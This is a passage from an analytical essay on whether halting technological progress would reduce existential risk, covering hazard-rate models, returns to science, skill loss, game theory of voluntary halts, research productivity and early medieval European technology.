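This is the survival formula again, but with a hazard rate that can change, so the integral adds up the rate over all future years. If the sum is infinite, people cannot survive forever. Under stagnation the rate stays at the same positive value, so the sum grows without limit. If technology advances, people have a chance of reaching a level where the rate falls towards zero, and moving faster shortens the time they spend at each dangerous level. For example, a stage with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year has a 39%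 chance of ending in catastrophe if people take a century to cross it, but a 22% chance if they take 50 years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would probably relive the nuclear stand-offs of the following century. If they kept returning to 1924, one of the replays would presumably end in disaster.

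This model gives no reason to expect that more advanced technology will be safer. A second model supplies one by letting a planner give up some consumption to reduce danger. If *x* is the share of potential output that people consume, the hazard rate is

δ = *kA*^α *x*^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

where *k* is a constant. Technology always raises the danger if *x* stays the same. But as people grow richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they sacrifice more for safety. The hazard rate first rises and then falls, much as some pollutants do when a country industrialises and later pays to clean its air. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve.

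The outcome depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, measured in the model by γ. If γ is above 1, the planner eventually spends enough on safety to give civilisation some chance of lasting for ever; otherwise, catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a conventional estimate, and set the present hazard rate at Stern's 0.1%. The rate then peaks in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65% chance of permanent survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Very slow progress would not be enough, because with their numbers permanent survival requires technology to grow faster than the fifth power of time in the long run.

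The date of a halt also matters in the simulation, which starts with a hazard rate of about 0.024% in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. If people had halted technology then, they could have expected to last about 4,000 years, compared with roughly 1,000 years if they halted it today.

Several of the model's assumptions, if wrong, could reverse its policy conclusions. One is that governments spend sensibly on safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that they don't. Another is that all technologies speed up together. In one of their counterexamples, protective measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and a catastrophe that people might otherwise have avoided becomes certain.

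The first version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020, drew other objections. In it, danger rose with consumption and fell with spending on safety. The philosopher David Thorstad replied, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, that the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology rather than consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer hazard equation answers him because it includes technology directly. Another commentary, *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, called the 2020 conclusions "not very robust" because they depended heavily on one simple equation. That criticism still applies, since nobody has data on civilisations' hazard rates to test either version.

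### When the danger lies in inventing

A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the model, imagined growth halting for 1,000 years. In the model, the hazard rate would stay constant, but the reader was thinking of transition risk and expected the rate to fall almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this possibility by multiplying the hazard rate by the speed of technological development raised to a power ζ. When ζ is above zero and development stops, the hazard rate is zero, so they accept that complete stagnation is "always the safest path of all". The economist Charles Jones compares this kind of development to Russian roulette, with each invention a pull of the trigger. If people will eventually make all the inventions anyway, speed doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping helps.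 This is the case where ζ equals 1. If ζ is larger, for instance because hurried laboratories skip safety checks, faster development increases the total risk.

The real world has both kinds of risk. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of growth that minimises total risk is usually positive. A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), quotes their reason, that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive", and infers that zero growth is never the safe choice. This follows only if the aim is to survive for ever. A halted world with a hazard rate of 1 in 870,000 a year would last 870,000 years on average, several times longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed, yet the model gives it a score of zero, the same as a world that ends next year.

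A long but temporary halt can also be worthwhile when both risks exist. Suppose that people have an 80% chance of surviving some dangerous transition now, and that preparation during a halt would raise it to 90%. The halt improves their overall chances if

exp(−*hT*) × 0.9 > 0.8

which means that *hT* must be below about 0.12. At Stern's hazard rate they could afford to wait for 118 years, and at Ord's rate for nuclear war almost 12,000.

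However, a delay makes a technology safer only if people use the time well. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would reduce this by about one percentage point. Natural hazards add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk a year, so on these very uncertain figures, a delay for research would remove far more risk than it added unless other dangers are large. But a Full Stop would end the safety research too. People who resumed development after a thousand years would face the same odds as before, unless they had learned something useful from philosophy or politics.

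### The price of a year of science

The economist Matt Clancy asked a narrower question, whether speeding up science slightly does more good than harm. In work first circulated in 2023, Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, assumed that science makes people richer and healthier until, at some point, it also lets many more people engineer deadly viruses. The yearly death rate then jumps, and a "time of perils" begins. If the perils have no end, bringing them forward by a year adds a year of exposure. Reduced to its essentials, the comparison says that faster science is worthwhile when

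*B* > *dL* + *pF*

Here *B* is the benefit of having a year's progress sooner, *d* is the extra share of people killed per year, and *L* is the loss if everyone alive died. In the last term, *p* is the extra yearly probability that civilisation ends, and *F* is the value of the future that would be lost. This inequality is much simpler than Clancy's full model, which also tracks income, health and population over time.

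Clancy found that if civilisation is in no danger of ending, science remains worthwhile until it kills about an extra 0.15% of humanity each year, or about 12 million people at the present population. To see whether the danger was likely to be that large, he used a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster saw a 4% chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and the median specialist saw about a 10% chance. Clancy judged that the deaths these forecasts implied were too few to outweigh the benefits of science.

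The risk of extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy estimated that the specialists' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts did. With the specialists' figures, accelerating science is not worthwhile in one version of his model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more for the same conclusion to follow. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters, but the tournament can't show which group is right about an event that has never happened.

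Clancy's model supports a permanent halt less than a brief one. A permanent halt gives up the benefit *B* every year and, if the perils have already begun, the vaccines and detectors that might have ended them. He considers the possibility that it is already too late to prevent the perils, in which case pausing science would give up gains in health and income without avoiding the danger. His figures cover only biological dangers, so they are not enough to decide whether to stop work on artificial intelligence.

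### Keeping what people already have

All of these calculations assume that people can stay at a chosen level of technology. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* points out that a society with fixed technology still changes. Its surroundings change too, and some of its methods gradually stop working.

If mining machines stopped improving, miners would need more and more fuel and labour for the same output as ore grades fell. American copper mines worked ore containing about 2% metal in the early twentieth century, but large mines now commonly work ore with about 0.5%, so producing a tonne of copper takes about 200 tonnes of rock instead of 50. Better machines have kept copper affordable. Recycling postpones the problem, but if people recover 95% of the copper each time, 60% remains after ten rounds and less than 1% after a hundred. A Steady State could last much longer if it ran on sunlight and common materials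 such as iron and aluminium.

Medicine and farming both have to deal with pathogens that evolve. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and the Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators estimated in *The Lancet* (2022) that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Doctors can slow resistance by prescribing fewer antibiotics, but a society that never developed another one would probably lose the use of many it already has. In 1998, scientists in Uganda found a strain of stem rust that could infect wheat varieties farmers had relied on for decades, and breeders had to find new sources of resistance. A society would have to allow some research just to keep its harvests at their present size, but plant breeders and vaccine makers use many of the same methods as someone engineering a pathogen.

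Skills can also disappear. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled a population of *N* learners who all try to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but now and then a learner does better than the teacher. The average skill changes in each generation by

−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *a* measures how far a typical copy falls short and *b* measures how much the copies vary. Larger populations contain more lucky learners, so they can maintain harder skills. The smallest population that can keep a skill is exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577). If *a* is five times *b*, this is about 83 people, but if a harder skill makes *a* eight times *b*, it is nearly 1,700.

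Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Their ancestors had stopped making bone tools thousands of years earlier and largely given up eating fish. They had a much smaller range of tools than people on the mainland. Henrich argued that a population of this size, with no neighbours to learn from, could not keep its most difficult skills.

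Henrich's critics doubt both his model and its application to Tasmania. The anthropologist Dwight Read (2006) argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment and way of life, so the changes need not have been losses. Krist Vaesen and colleagues, in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), added that the model assumes learners can identify and copy the best performer, and that studies of other societies do not consistently find more complex tools in larger populations. Laboratory evidence is more favourable to Henrich. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of different sizes learn to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net in a computer game, and larger groups were better at preserving the net. This shows that group size can matter, but not that it explains what happened in Tasmania.

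A skill can be lost even in a world of eight billion people, because it depends on the much smaller number who practise it. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in some nuclear warheads, around the end of the Cold War. When engineers needed more in the 2000s, they found that their predecessors had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had left. They spent years relearning the process, and discovered that an impurity nobody had thought important was essential to it. A Steady State could avoid such losses by continuing to make each product, which a Full Stop might not do. Some losses would be welcome. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that if people stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons, they might eventually forget enough to "uninvent" them.

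In the past, regions that lost skills could often recover them from somewhere else. *Why safety is not safe* argues that when a whole civilisation faltered, another carried on, but that globalisation may soon leave no separate civilisation to do so. If the entire world agreed to stop inventing, it would also have to decide whether engineers who rediscovered a lost technique were breaking the rules.

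### Ten simulated futures

In a 2026 sequel to *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Blanco and colleagues simulated how that paper's ten scenarios might unfold over 1,000 years. Each year, technology grows by a fixed amount and people use up a fixed amount of resources. Civilisation collapses if the resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some decades and starts again with a fraction of its original resources. Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times with slightly different values, and measured the share of the thousand years in which civilisation was active.

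The table lists their main assumptions beside the results. The growth column shows how much technology would grow if nothing interrupted it, and the resource column shows how long the original stock would last.

| Scenario | Growth in 1,000 years | Resources last | Disaster risk per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 10% | For ever | None | Never collapsed |
| Out of Eden | 20% | For ever | None | Never collapsed |
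| Transhumanism | 30% | 25,000 years | 0.05% | No collapse in about two-thirds of runs |
| Deus Ex Machina | 110% | 692 years | None | About 1.5 collapses; active 91% of the time |
| Ouroboros | 150% | 615 years | None | About 2 collapses; active 87% of the time |
| Sword of Damocles | 180% | 1,600 years | 0.5% | About 4.5 collapses |
| Big Brother is Watching | 200% | 333 years | 0.3% | Nearly 10 collapses |
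| Wild West | 260% | 467 years | 0.1% | Collapsed in every run |
| Living with the Land | 600% | 240 years | None | About 6.6 collapses; active 38% of the time |
| Restoration | 600% | 267 years | 0.1% | About 7.5 collapses; active 57% of the time |

None of the ten scenarios has completely stationary technology, although the earlier paper described three as stable with zero growth. The three closest to stationary did best in the simulation, but that is not evidence for a Steady State, because in the model technology affects neither resource use nor the risk of disaster. Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapsed because Blanco and colleagues gave them no disasters and resources that never ran down. The researchers say they chose the values governing collapse and recovery to fit each story, rather than taking them from observation.

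Simple arithmetic reproduces some of the other results. Living with the Land, supposedly a low-impact society, uses resources faster than any other scenario and exhausts them after 240 years. It then alternates between a century of dormancy and 24 years of activity. Including the first 240 years, it is active for about 39% of a 1,000-year period, almost exactly what the simulation found. For Transhumanism, the survival formula gives a 61% chance of avoiding disaster for 1,000 years, close to the reported two-thirds.

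The simulation is more useful for comparing remedies. When Blanco and colleagues varied one assumption at a time, the rate at which people used resources and the share they recovered after a collapse usually made the most difference. In the Sword of Damocles scenario, where disasters came too often for resources to matter much, the risk of disaster made more difference. This suggests that people planning a Steady State would need stores of seeds, tools and instructions as well as low consumption, since any society that lasts long enough will probably have to rebuild.

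### Would a good plateau be a catastrophe?

A permanent technological standstill would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, even if it were safe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defined technological maturity as having capabilities that allow close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. In his view, a civilisation that never reaches maturity loses most of its potential, however pleasant life in it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define existential catastrophe more narrowly, as extinction or an equally complete loss of welfare, so their case against stagnation does not depend on Bostrom's view.

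Bostrom's argument rests largely on the number of possible future lives. If a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. He estimated that a mature civilisation spread through space could support at least 10^52, if computers could run human minds. Anyone who thinks each additional happy life makes the world better by the same amount must conclude that a plateau on Earth would lose almost all of the future's potential value. The plateau would also probably last less than a billion years. If the risk of extinction from natural disasters were 1 in 870,000 a year, people could expect to survive for less than a thousandth of that time unless their existing technology could protect them.

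Other moral views lead to a different answer. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that people should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. On that view, failing to settle another galaxy wrongs none of the people who would have lived there, whereas extinction might kill billions who want to go on living. Torres, who had once recommended transhumanism, later turned against Bostrom's outlook and in *Against Longtermism* (2021) attacked it for treating unfulfilled technological potential as a disaster on the scale of extinction.

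The view that a plateau would be good enough also has a problem, because people would still fall ill. If medicine stopped advancing today, children would go on dying of cancers that later doctors might have cured, and this would be a loss to people who actually exist. A defender of the plateau could accept this loss, as Joy did, to avoid extinction, but would then have to show that the halt reduces that risk, which again depends on the hazard rate.

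The disagreement is much smaller when the halt can end. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. Someone who shares his values could therefore support a halt lasting centuries, if it made the eventual transition safer and people remained able and allowed to resume technological development.

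## Why is a voluntary halt hard to sustain?

If nobody can compel anyone else, a halt lasts only as long as every government, company and laboratory able to break it chooses not to. Some will be tempted to break it because they fear a rival, and others because they think the halt is a mistake. Even those who keep their promise will eventually hand control to successors who never made it.

### Rivals who copy or lose

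The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out the argument from rivalry in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term as an accusation, but Dafoe thought competition could make a version of the view true. Societies whose techniques make them richer or stronger in war tend to conquer or outgrow their neighbours, and neighbours often survive by copying them. Over time these techniques spread, even among people who would have preferred to do without them. After Britain twice defeated Qing China, for example, officials who wanted to preserve the Confucian order built arsenals in the 1860s to make modern guns and steamships.

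The philosopher Christopher Bertram had argued similarly, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, that better technology raises a society's chance of surviving conflict but does not guarantee it. *Rise of the War Machines*, an analysis of pre-industrial societies over almost 10,000 years, offers some historical support. It found that world population, contact between regions and earlier advances such as iron-working and horse riding strongly predicted changes in military technology, but the size and sophistication of individual states mattered little. This suggests that no single government could have controlled how far weapons developed. The study is only indirect evidence for Dafoe's argument, because it concerns when weapons changed and not which societies survived.

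Dafoe's argument applies best on a large scale. One country may neglect a useful technique for decades. His account is also compatible with Cardwell's Law, the observation that no society stays inventive for long, provided another society takes over. But this kind of selection cannot protect anyone from a technology that eventually kills everybody, because it favors whoever gains an advantage now, and nobody would survive an extinction to benefit from having refused the technology.

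### When two rivals can both hold back

Suppose two states, A and B, are deciding whether to develop a weapon. A state that develops it alone gains 4, and its rival loses 6. If both develop it, neither gains an advantage. Each weapons programme also creates a danger of accident or war that lowers each state's payoff by *h*. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| Choices | Small danger (*h* = 2) | Large danger (*h* = 5) |
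|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A develops, B halts | 2, −8 | −1, −11 |
| A halts, B develops | −8, 2 | −11, −1 |
| Both develop | −4, −4 | −10, −10 |

When the danger is small, A does better by developing the weapon whatever B does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B halts, and −4 instead of −8 if B develops. B faces the same choice, so both develop and each gets −4, although both would have preferred the halt. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

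When the danger is large, a state that expects its rival to halt will halt too, because developing the weapon alone would leave it worse off. Mutual restraint is then stable. But mutual development is also stable, since a state that halted alone would get −11 instead of −10. With these figures, each state should halt only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Halting is better whatever the rival does only if *h* is above 6, the loss from falling behind. Governments act on the danger they believe in, so convincing evidence of a risk could make an unstable halt stable.

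Even when the danger is small, states that deal with each other every year can sustain restraint by threatening to retaliate. If the payoffs recur annually, and B will develop the weapon permanently once it catches A cheating, A weighs a gain of 2 a year before discovery against a loss of 4 a year afterwards. A government that values each year at 90% of the one before would keep its promise if it expected B to discover any cheating within about ten years. At 70%, it would need to expect discovery within about three. The threat is useless if the violator stays hidden, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the ban, or if the weapon gives the violator such a lead that its rival can no longer retaliate.

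### More actors, more chances to break it

Most technologies would require agreement among more than two parties. If each of *N* actors has a yearly probability *p* of breaking the halt, independently of the others and of earlier years, the halt lasts *T* years with probability

(1 − *p*)^(*NT*)

If each of ten actors has a 1% chance per year of breaking a halt, the halt has about a 37% chance of lasting ten years and less than a 1% chance of lasting fifty. With two actors, the chance of lasting fifty years is about 37%. For a halt among ten actors to have a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years, each actor's yearly chance of breaking it would have to be about 1 in 14,000.

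The formula overstates the danger when the actors act for the same reasons. Ten governments that fear the same disease and admit the same inspectors will tend to keep the halt together or abandon it together. If they all break it in the same year or not at all, the halt has about a 61% chance of lasting fifty years, although each government is as likely to break it as before. The years are not independent either, because a government that has complied for decades is probably more reliable than average. A breach also doesn't always end a halt. A small country that starts a forbidden programme might need many years to achieve anything, which gives other countries time to persuade it to stop.

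A halt can also fail when everyone involved wants only what is best for humanity. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. The paper calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

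In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose that the true value *V* is negative, so that nobody should act. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is less than *x*, one person wrongly decides to act with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one of *N* people does so with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

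If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, one person has a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. Once war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this triggered the British atomic project. They think it may be too early to say whether he was wrong to speak. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a landowner, was wrong to bring a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same and had not, and the rabbits' descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

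The proposed remedy is for people who could each act alone to become less willing to do so. They could share their evidence, take a vote, or demand a higher estimated benefit before acting. American microbiologists did something similar in mid-1974, when they agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed guidelines for resuming the work. That pause was short, and members of the profession could easily meet. A similar pause between countries is harder to organise because the most optimistic government can still permit the research, even if every scientist obeys national law.

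The same problem can prevent a halt from starting. If a treaty takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it, the least supportive government can block it alone.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede in the original paper that history does not clearly favour conformity. Dissidents and inventors have often done good by defying almost everyone around them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped them. A particular halt may still be a mistake, in which case whoever breaks it benefits everyone.

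### Why promises wear out

Someone who breaks a halt may keep most of the profit while sharing the risk with everyone else. For example, a project might earn its owner a billion dollars but have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. Many owners would accept that risk to their own lives for far less money, yet the expected number of deaths is 800,000. To sustain the halt, a company has to resist this temptation every year.

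Research that remains legal also makes forbidden work cheaper. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 by the early 2020s. If ten actors can afford a forbidden project and each has a 0.1% chance per year of starting it, the halt has about a 61% chance of lasting fifty years. If falling costs double the number of actors who can afford it every ten years, that chance drops to less than 5%. A Full Stop would avoid most of this problem, because the other research would stop too, but it would be harder to agree on than a narrow ban.

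The people who accept a halt are usually those who fear the technology most. Their successors live with the drawbacks of the halt every day but may know of the danger only from history books. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against ballistic missiles, but thirty years later President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty, calling it a relic of the Cold War. An AI company's promise to pause dangerous work also depends on its future managers and investors.

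Bostrom made a broader claim in his 2009 paper, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compared research effort to sand poured into a box. Where the sand is poured affects which part fills first, but with enough sand the whole box fills. A neglected field becomes easier to explore as general knowledge and instruments improve, until even a tiny effort is enough.

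The conjecture applies only if development efforts continue, so it gives no reason to think a Full Stop, in which they cease, is impossible. It implies that a permanent ban on one technology will fail if research continues elsewhere. But Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture would be false if people never developed some technology that they could have developed, and a successful permanent ban would be such a case. The conjecture therefore assumes that permanent bans fail, with the spread of general knowledge as the reason. It also has no deadline, so a ban that lasted 10,000 years would not disprove it.

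### Is the next invention inevitable?

Critics have long objected that technological determinism is antidemocratic. Dotson (2015) examined how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. Citizens who believe this about a technology have little reason to ask whether they want it, so nobody finds out whether they could have refused it.

The belief that a technology is inevitable can also help bring it about. *Making AI Inevitable* argues that people who think a transformative technology is certain to arrive feel pressure to build it first. In the game with the large danger, a state should develop the weapon if it puts the chance of its rival halting below 50%. Two governments that would both have held back could therefore race because each had heard that the race was inevitable.

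Predictions of inevitability also have a mixed record. *Making AI Inevitable* recalls the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a general law of accelerating progress from the growth of coal extraction. He later expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Vinge wrote in 1983 that he was more certain of the Singularity than of how it would come about. In 1993, he cited the desire for competitive advantage as one reason to expect it. The argument from competition is better than extrapolation, but it again raises the question of whether rivals can agree to a halt.

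*No True Scotland* collects surprising differences between premodern societies and argues that more technological paths were viable than people tend to assume. In ancient Mexico, for instance, craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, but nobody is known to have used wheeled carts, probably in part because there were no large animals to pull them. But many of these differences lasted because societies had little contact with one another. Mexicans adopted carts after the Spanish conquest, much as Dafoe's account would suggest. The examples are better evidence that isolated societies can differ than that a closely connected world could leave a useful technology alone.

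### How much research would people have to give up?

The economics of research gives another reason to doubt inevitability. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues defined research productivity as the growth rate per researcher. For the American economy, they measured growth by total factor productivity, the output that extra workers and machines do not explain. They measured research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold while research productivity fell 41-fold.

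They found the same pattern in narrower fields. Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, but by the time of the study this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease treatments. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), a discussion of the controversy over these findings, reports that overall research productivity halves every 13 years, so a country would have to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate. One proposed explanation is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new.

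Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises productivity by a given percentage, so each improvement must be larger than the last to count as the same amount of progress. These figures therefore do not mean that researchers are running out of inventions. Bloom and colleagues admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what this implies if the population shrinks. In a simplified version of his model, everyone has some chance of discovering ideas, and the growth rate of knowledge *A* is

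(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = α*N*^λ *A*^(−β)

Here *N* is the number of people, α is a constant, and λ shows how much extra people add to discovery. If λ is below 1, doubling their number produces less than twice as many ideas, for instance because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If the population falls at a rate η, knowledge approaches a ceiling

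*A** = *A*₀ (1 + β*g*/(λη))^(1/β)

where *A*₀ is the present level and *g* its present growth rate. If both *g* and η are 1% a year, Jones's estimates of the other values put the ceiling for income per person at 60% to 90% above today's level. Progress would therefore end without anyone banning it, though by this formula technology would take roughly 50 to 75 years to cover half the distance to its ceiling.

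Jones was worried about falling birth rates, which in rich countries were already too low to keep the population constant. But *N* can also stand for the number of researchers, in which case the model gives a rough idea of how much research people would have to give up. The table uses one of his sets of values, β = 3 and λ = 1, and starts from growth of 1% a year.

| Research effort | Technology after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Ceiling |
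|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 59% higher | 214% higher | None |
| Falls by 90% at once, then stays constant | 9% higher | 59% higher | None |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 43% higher | 59% higher | 59% higher |
| Shrinks by 10% a year | 9% higher | 9% higher | 9% higher |

A cut that leaves some researchers at work only slows progress. After a 90% cut, those who remain need 1,000 years to achieve what the full workforce would have achieved in 100. If λ is 0.75, closer to Jones's other set of values, they take less than six times as long as the full workforce, because they duplicate less of one another's work. To keep technology permanently within 10% of its present level, research effort would have to shrink by about 9% a year, halving roughly every eight years.

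A halt could therefore last a long time despite a few secret laboratories, provided that they depended on broad progress that almost everyone else had stopped making. This weakens Kurzweil's claim that a ban would leave underground work unimpeded. But the model describes average productivity, so it is much less reassuring about a single invention. A small team might take a few months to complete the last step towards a dangerous virus, even when a further 1% of economic growth would take thousands of people. A ceiling 59% above today's technology also leaves room for many inventions, some of which could be deadly. And if computers can do research, the number of human researchers no longer limits progress.

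A Steady State would still need plant breeders to protect its harvests, and in the model their discoveries add to knowledge like anyone else's. A population that shrank by 1% a year would fall from eight billion to about 50 million in 500 years, and it might begin to lose difficult skills, a loss Jones does not model. The population might also stop shrinking. Jones mentions that selection may favour groups with high birth rates, such as Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. If the descendants of such groups also had large families, the population could eventually grow again, and so could the number of people looking for new ideas.

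## Was technology stationary in early medieval Europe?

If rivals, dissenters and successors all tend to break a halt, a standstill that lasted for centuries would be a striking exception. Max More thought he had found one in western Europe between about 500 and 1000, which he described as something very close to a Full Stop. When the website Edge asked in 2013 what people should worry about, Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher with a classical education, answered that the fall of Rome had brought the Western world "stasis" for the better part of a thousand years, and that it could happen again. Treder likewise called the end of his Stagnation scenario "the second Dark Ages".

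The comparison with early medieval Europe supports a Full Stop or a Steady State only if technology stayed at roughly one level, someone chose or imposed that level, and the standstill extended beyond one region. O'Reilly claimed that the dark ages were partly "a choice", but conceded that progress had moved to other parts of the world.

### What people stopped making

Britain provides the best evidence that people lost skills. In *A Return to Prehistory?*, the archaeologist Ward-Perkins (2005) writes that potters there stopped using the wheel in the early fifth century and did not use it again for almost 300 years. Builders also stopped using mortared stone and brick. Trade and manufacturing became simpler than before the Romans arrived, and southern Britain returned to that pre-Roman level only in about 700, when it again had wheel-made pottery, silver coins and trading towns. Robin Fleming's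 *The Material Fall of Roman Britain, 300-525 CE* (2021) adds smelting, plank-making, quarrying and tanning to the list of skills that largely disappeared.

Ward-Perkins tentatively suggests that potters gave up the wheel because too few customers remained. Suppose a potter with a wheel can make 5,000 pots a year and each household breaks five a year. To sell them all, the potter needs 1,000 households within reach, each with something to trade. If roads become dangerous and coins stop circulating, each family will do better to shape its own pots by hand. Once the last wheel potter dies without an apprentice, the skill is lost, much as it is in Henrich's model when a group has too few learners.

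Goldsmiths still had customers after the Roman period, and the treasure buried with an East Anglian ruler at Sutton Hoo in the early seventh century includes superb local jewellery set with garnets. It also includes a plain pottery bottle. Ward-Perkins thinks this was a prized import because it had been made on a wheel, though a peasant might have owned a similar one in Roman times.

The losses were smaller on the Continent. Ward-Perkins describes how potters in northern Italy kept the wheel but went from making a wide range of jugs, plates and casseroles to making little more than a simple round cooking pot. Potters in southern Italy and the Rhineland went on making practical wheel-turned wares and selling them fairly widely. People in Britain could therefore relearn lost skills from their neighbours. When Benedict Biscop founded a monastery at Wearmouth in the 670s, he brought masons from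 Gaul to build a stone church and then sent for glaziers, because nobody in Britain knew how to make window glass.

The dates fit More's argument poorly because most of Britain's losses came before 500. The period he chose therefore begins near the low point and includes much of the recovery.

Lead pollution provides a longer and more continuous record. Smelting lead ore for silver releases lead into the air, and some of it falls on Greenland, where snow buries it. McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars*, measured this lead several times for each year of snowfall between 1100 BC and AD 800. They found that it rose when empires expanded and fell during plagues and wars.

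Delile, Dendievel and colleagues (2026), in *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, compared the lead in 19 European peat bogs with the chemical signatures of known ores. Their index is the average number of matches per peat sample. It roughly halved during the Roman period, to about 63 for 250 to 500, and then fell to about 42 for 500 to 1000, lower than in the Bronze Age. It recovered to about 91 between 1000 and 1300. Researchers still dispute how much of the early medieval decline was due to plague, a colder climate and the weakening of western governments.

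These measurements reflect how much ore people smelted, and are weak evidence of what they knew. Lead in the Greenland ice fell by about two-thirds in the late Roman period, yet in the early fourth century Roman engineers were still putting up some of the largest vaulted buildings of antiquity. A miner may know everything his great-grandfather knew and still cause no pollution, if nobody is buying silver or people are melting down old metal instead.

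Output grew after 500. *Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth in medieval silver production* (McConnell, Chellman and colleagues, 2019) used more ice cores to extend the record to the present. McConnell told Popular Science that he had always heard the Middle Ages were flat, but that the ice showed "really vigorous growth", especially between 500 and 1300. The low figure from the bogs is compatible with this growth because it is an average over five centuries. Much of western Europe's new silver before the tenth century came from the mines at Melle in France, which supplied the coinage of Charlemagne and his successors.

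Historians also count shipwrecks to estimate trade. A. J. Parker's catalogue, *Ancient Shipwrecks of the Mediterranean and the Roman Provinces* (1992), lists more than a thousand. The number peaks around the first centuries BC and AD and falls to a small fraction of that by the seventh century. The count exaggerates the decline in trade because divers find old wrecks mainly by their cargoes of amphorae, the clay jars used to ship wine and oil, and merchants increasingly switched to wooden barrels, which rot and leave little to see.

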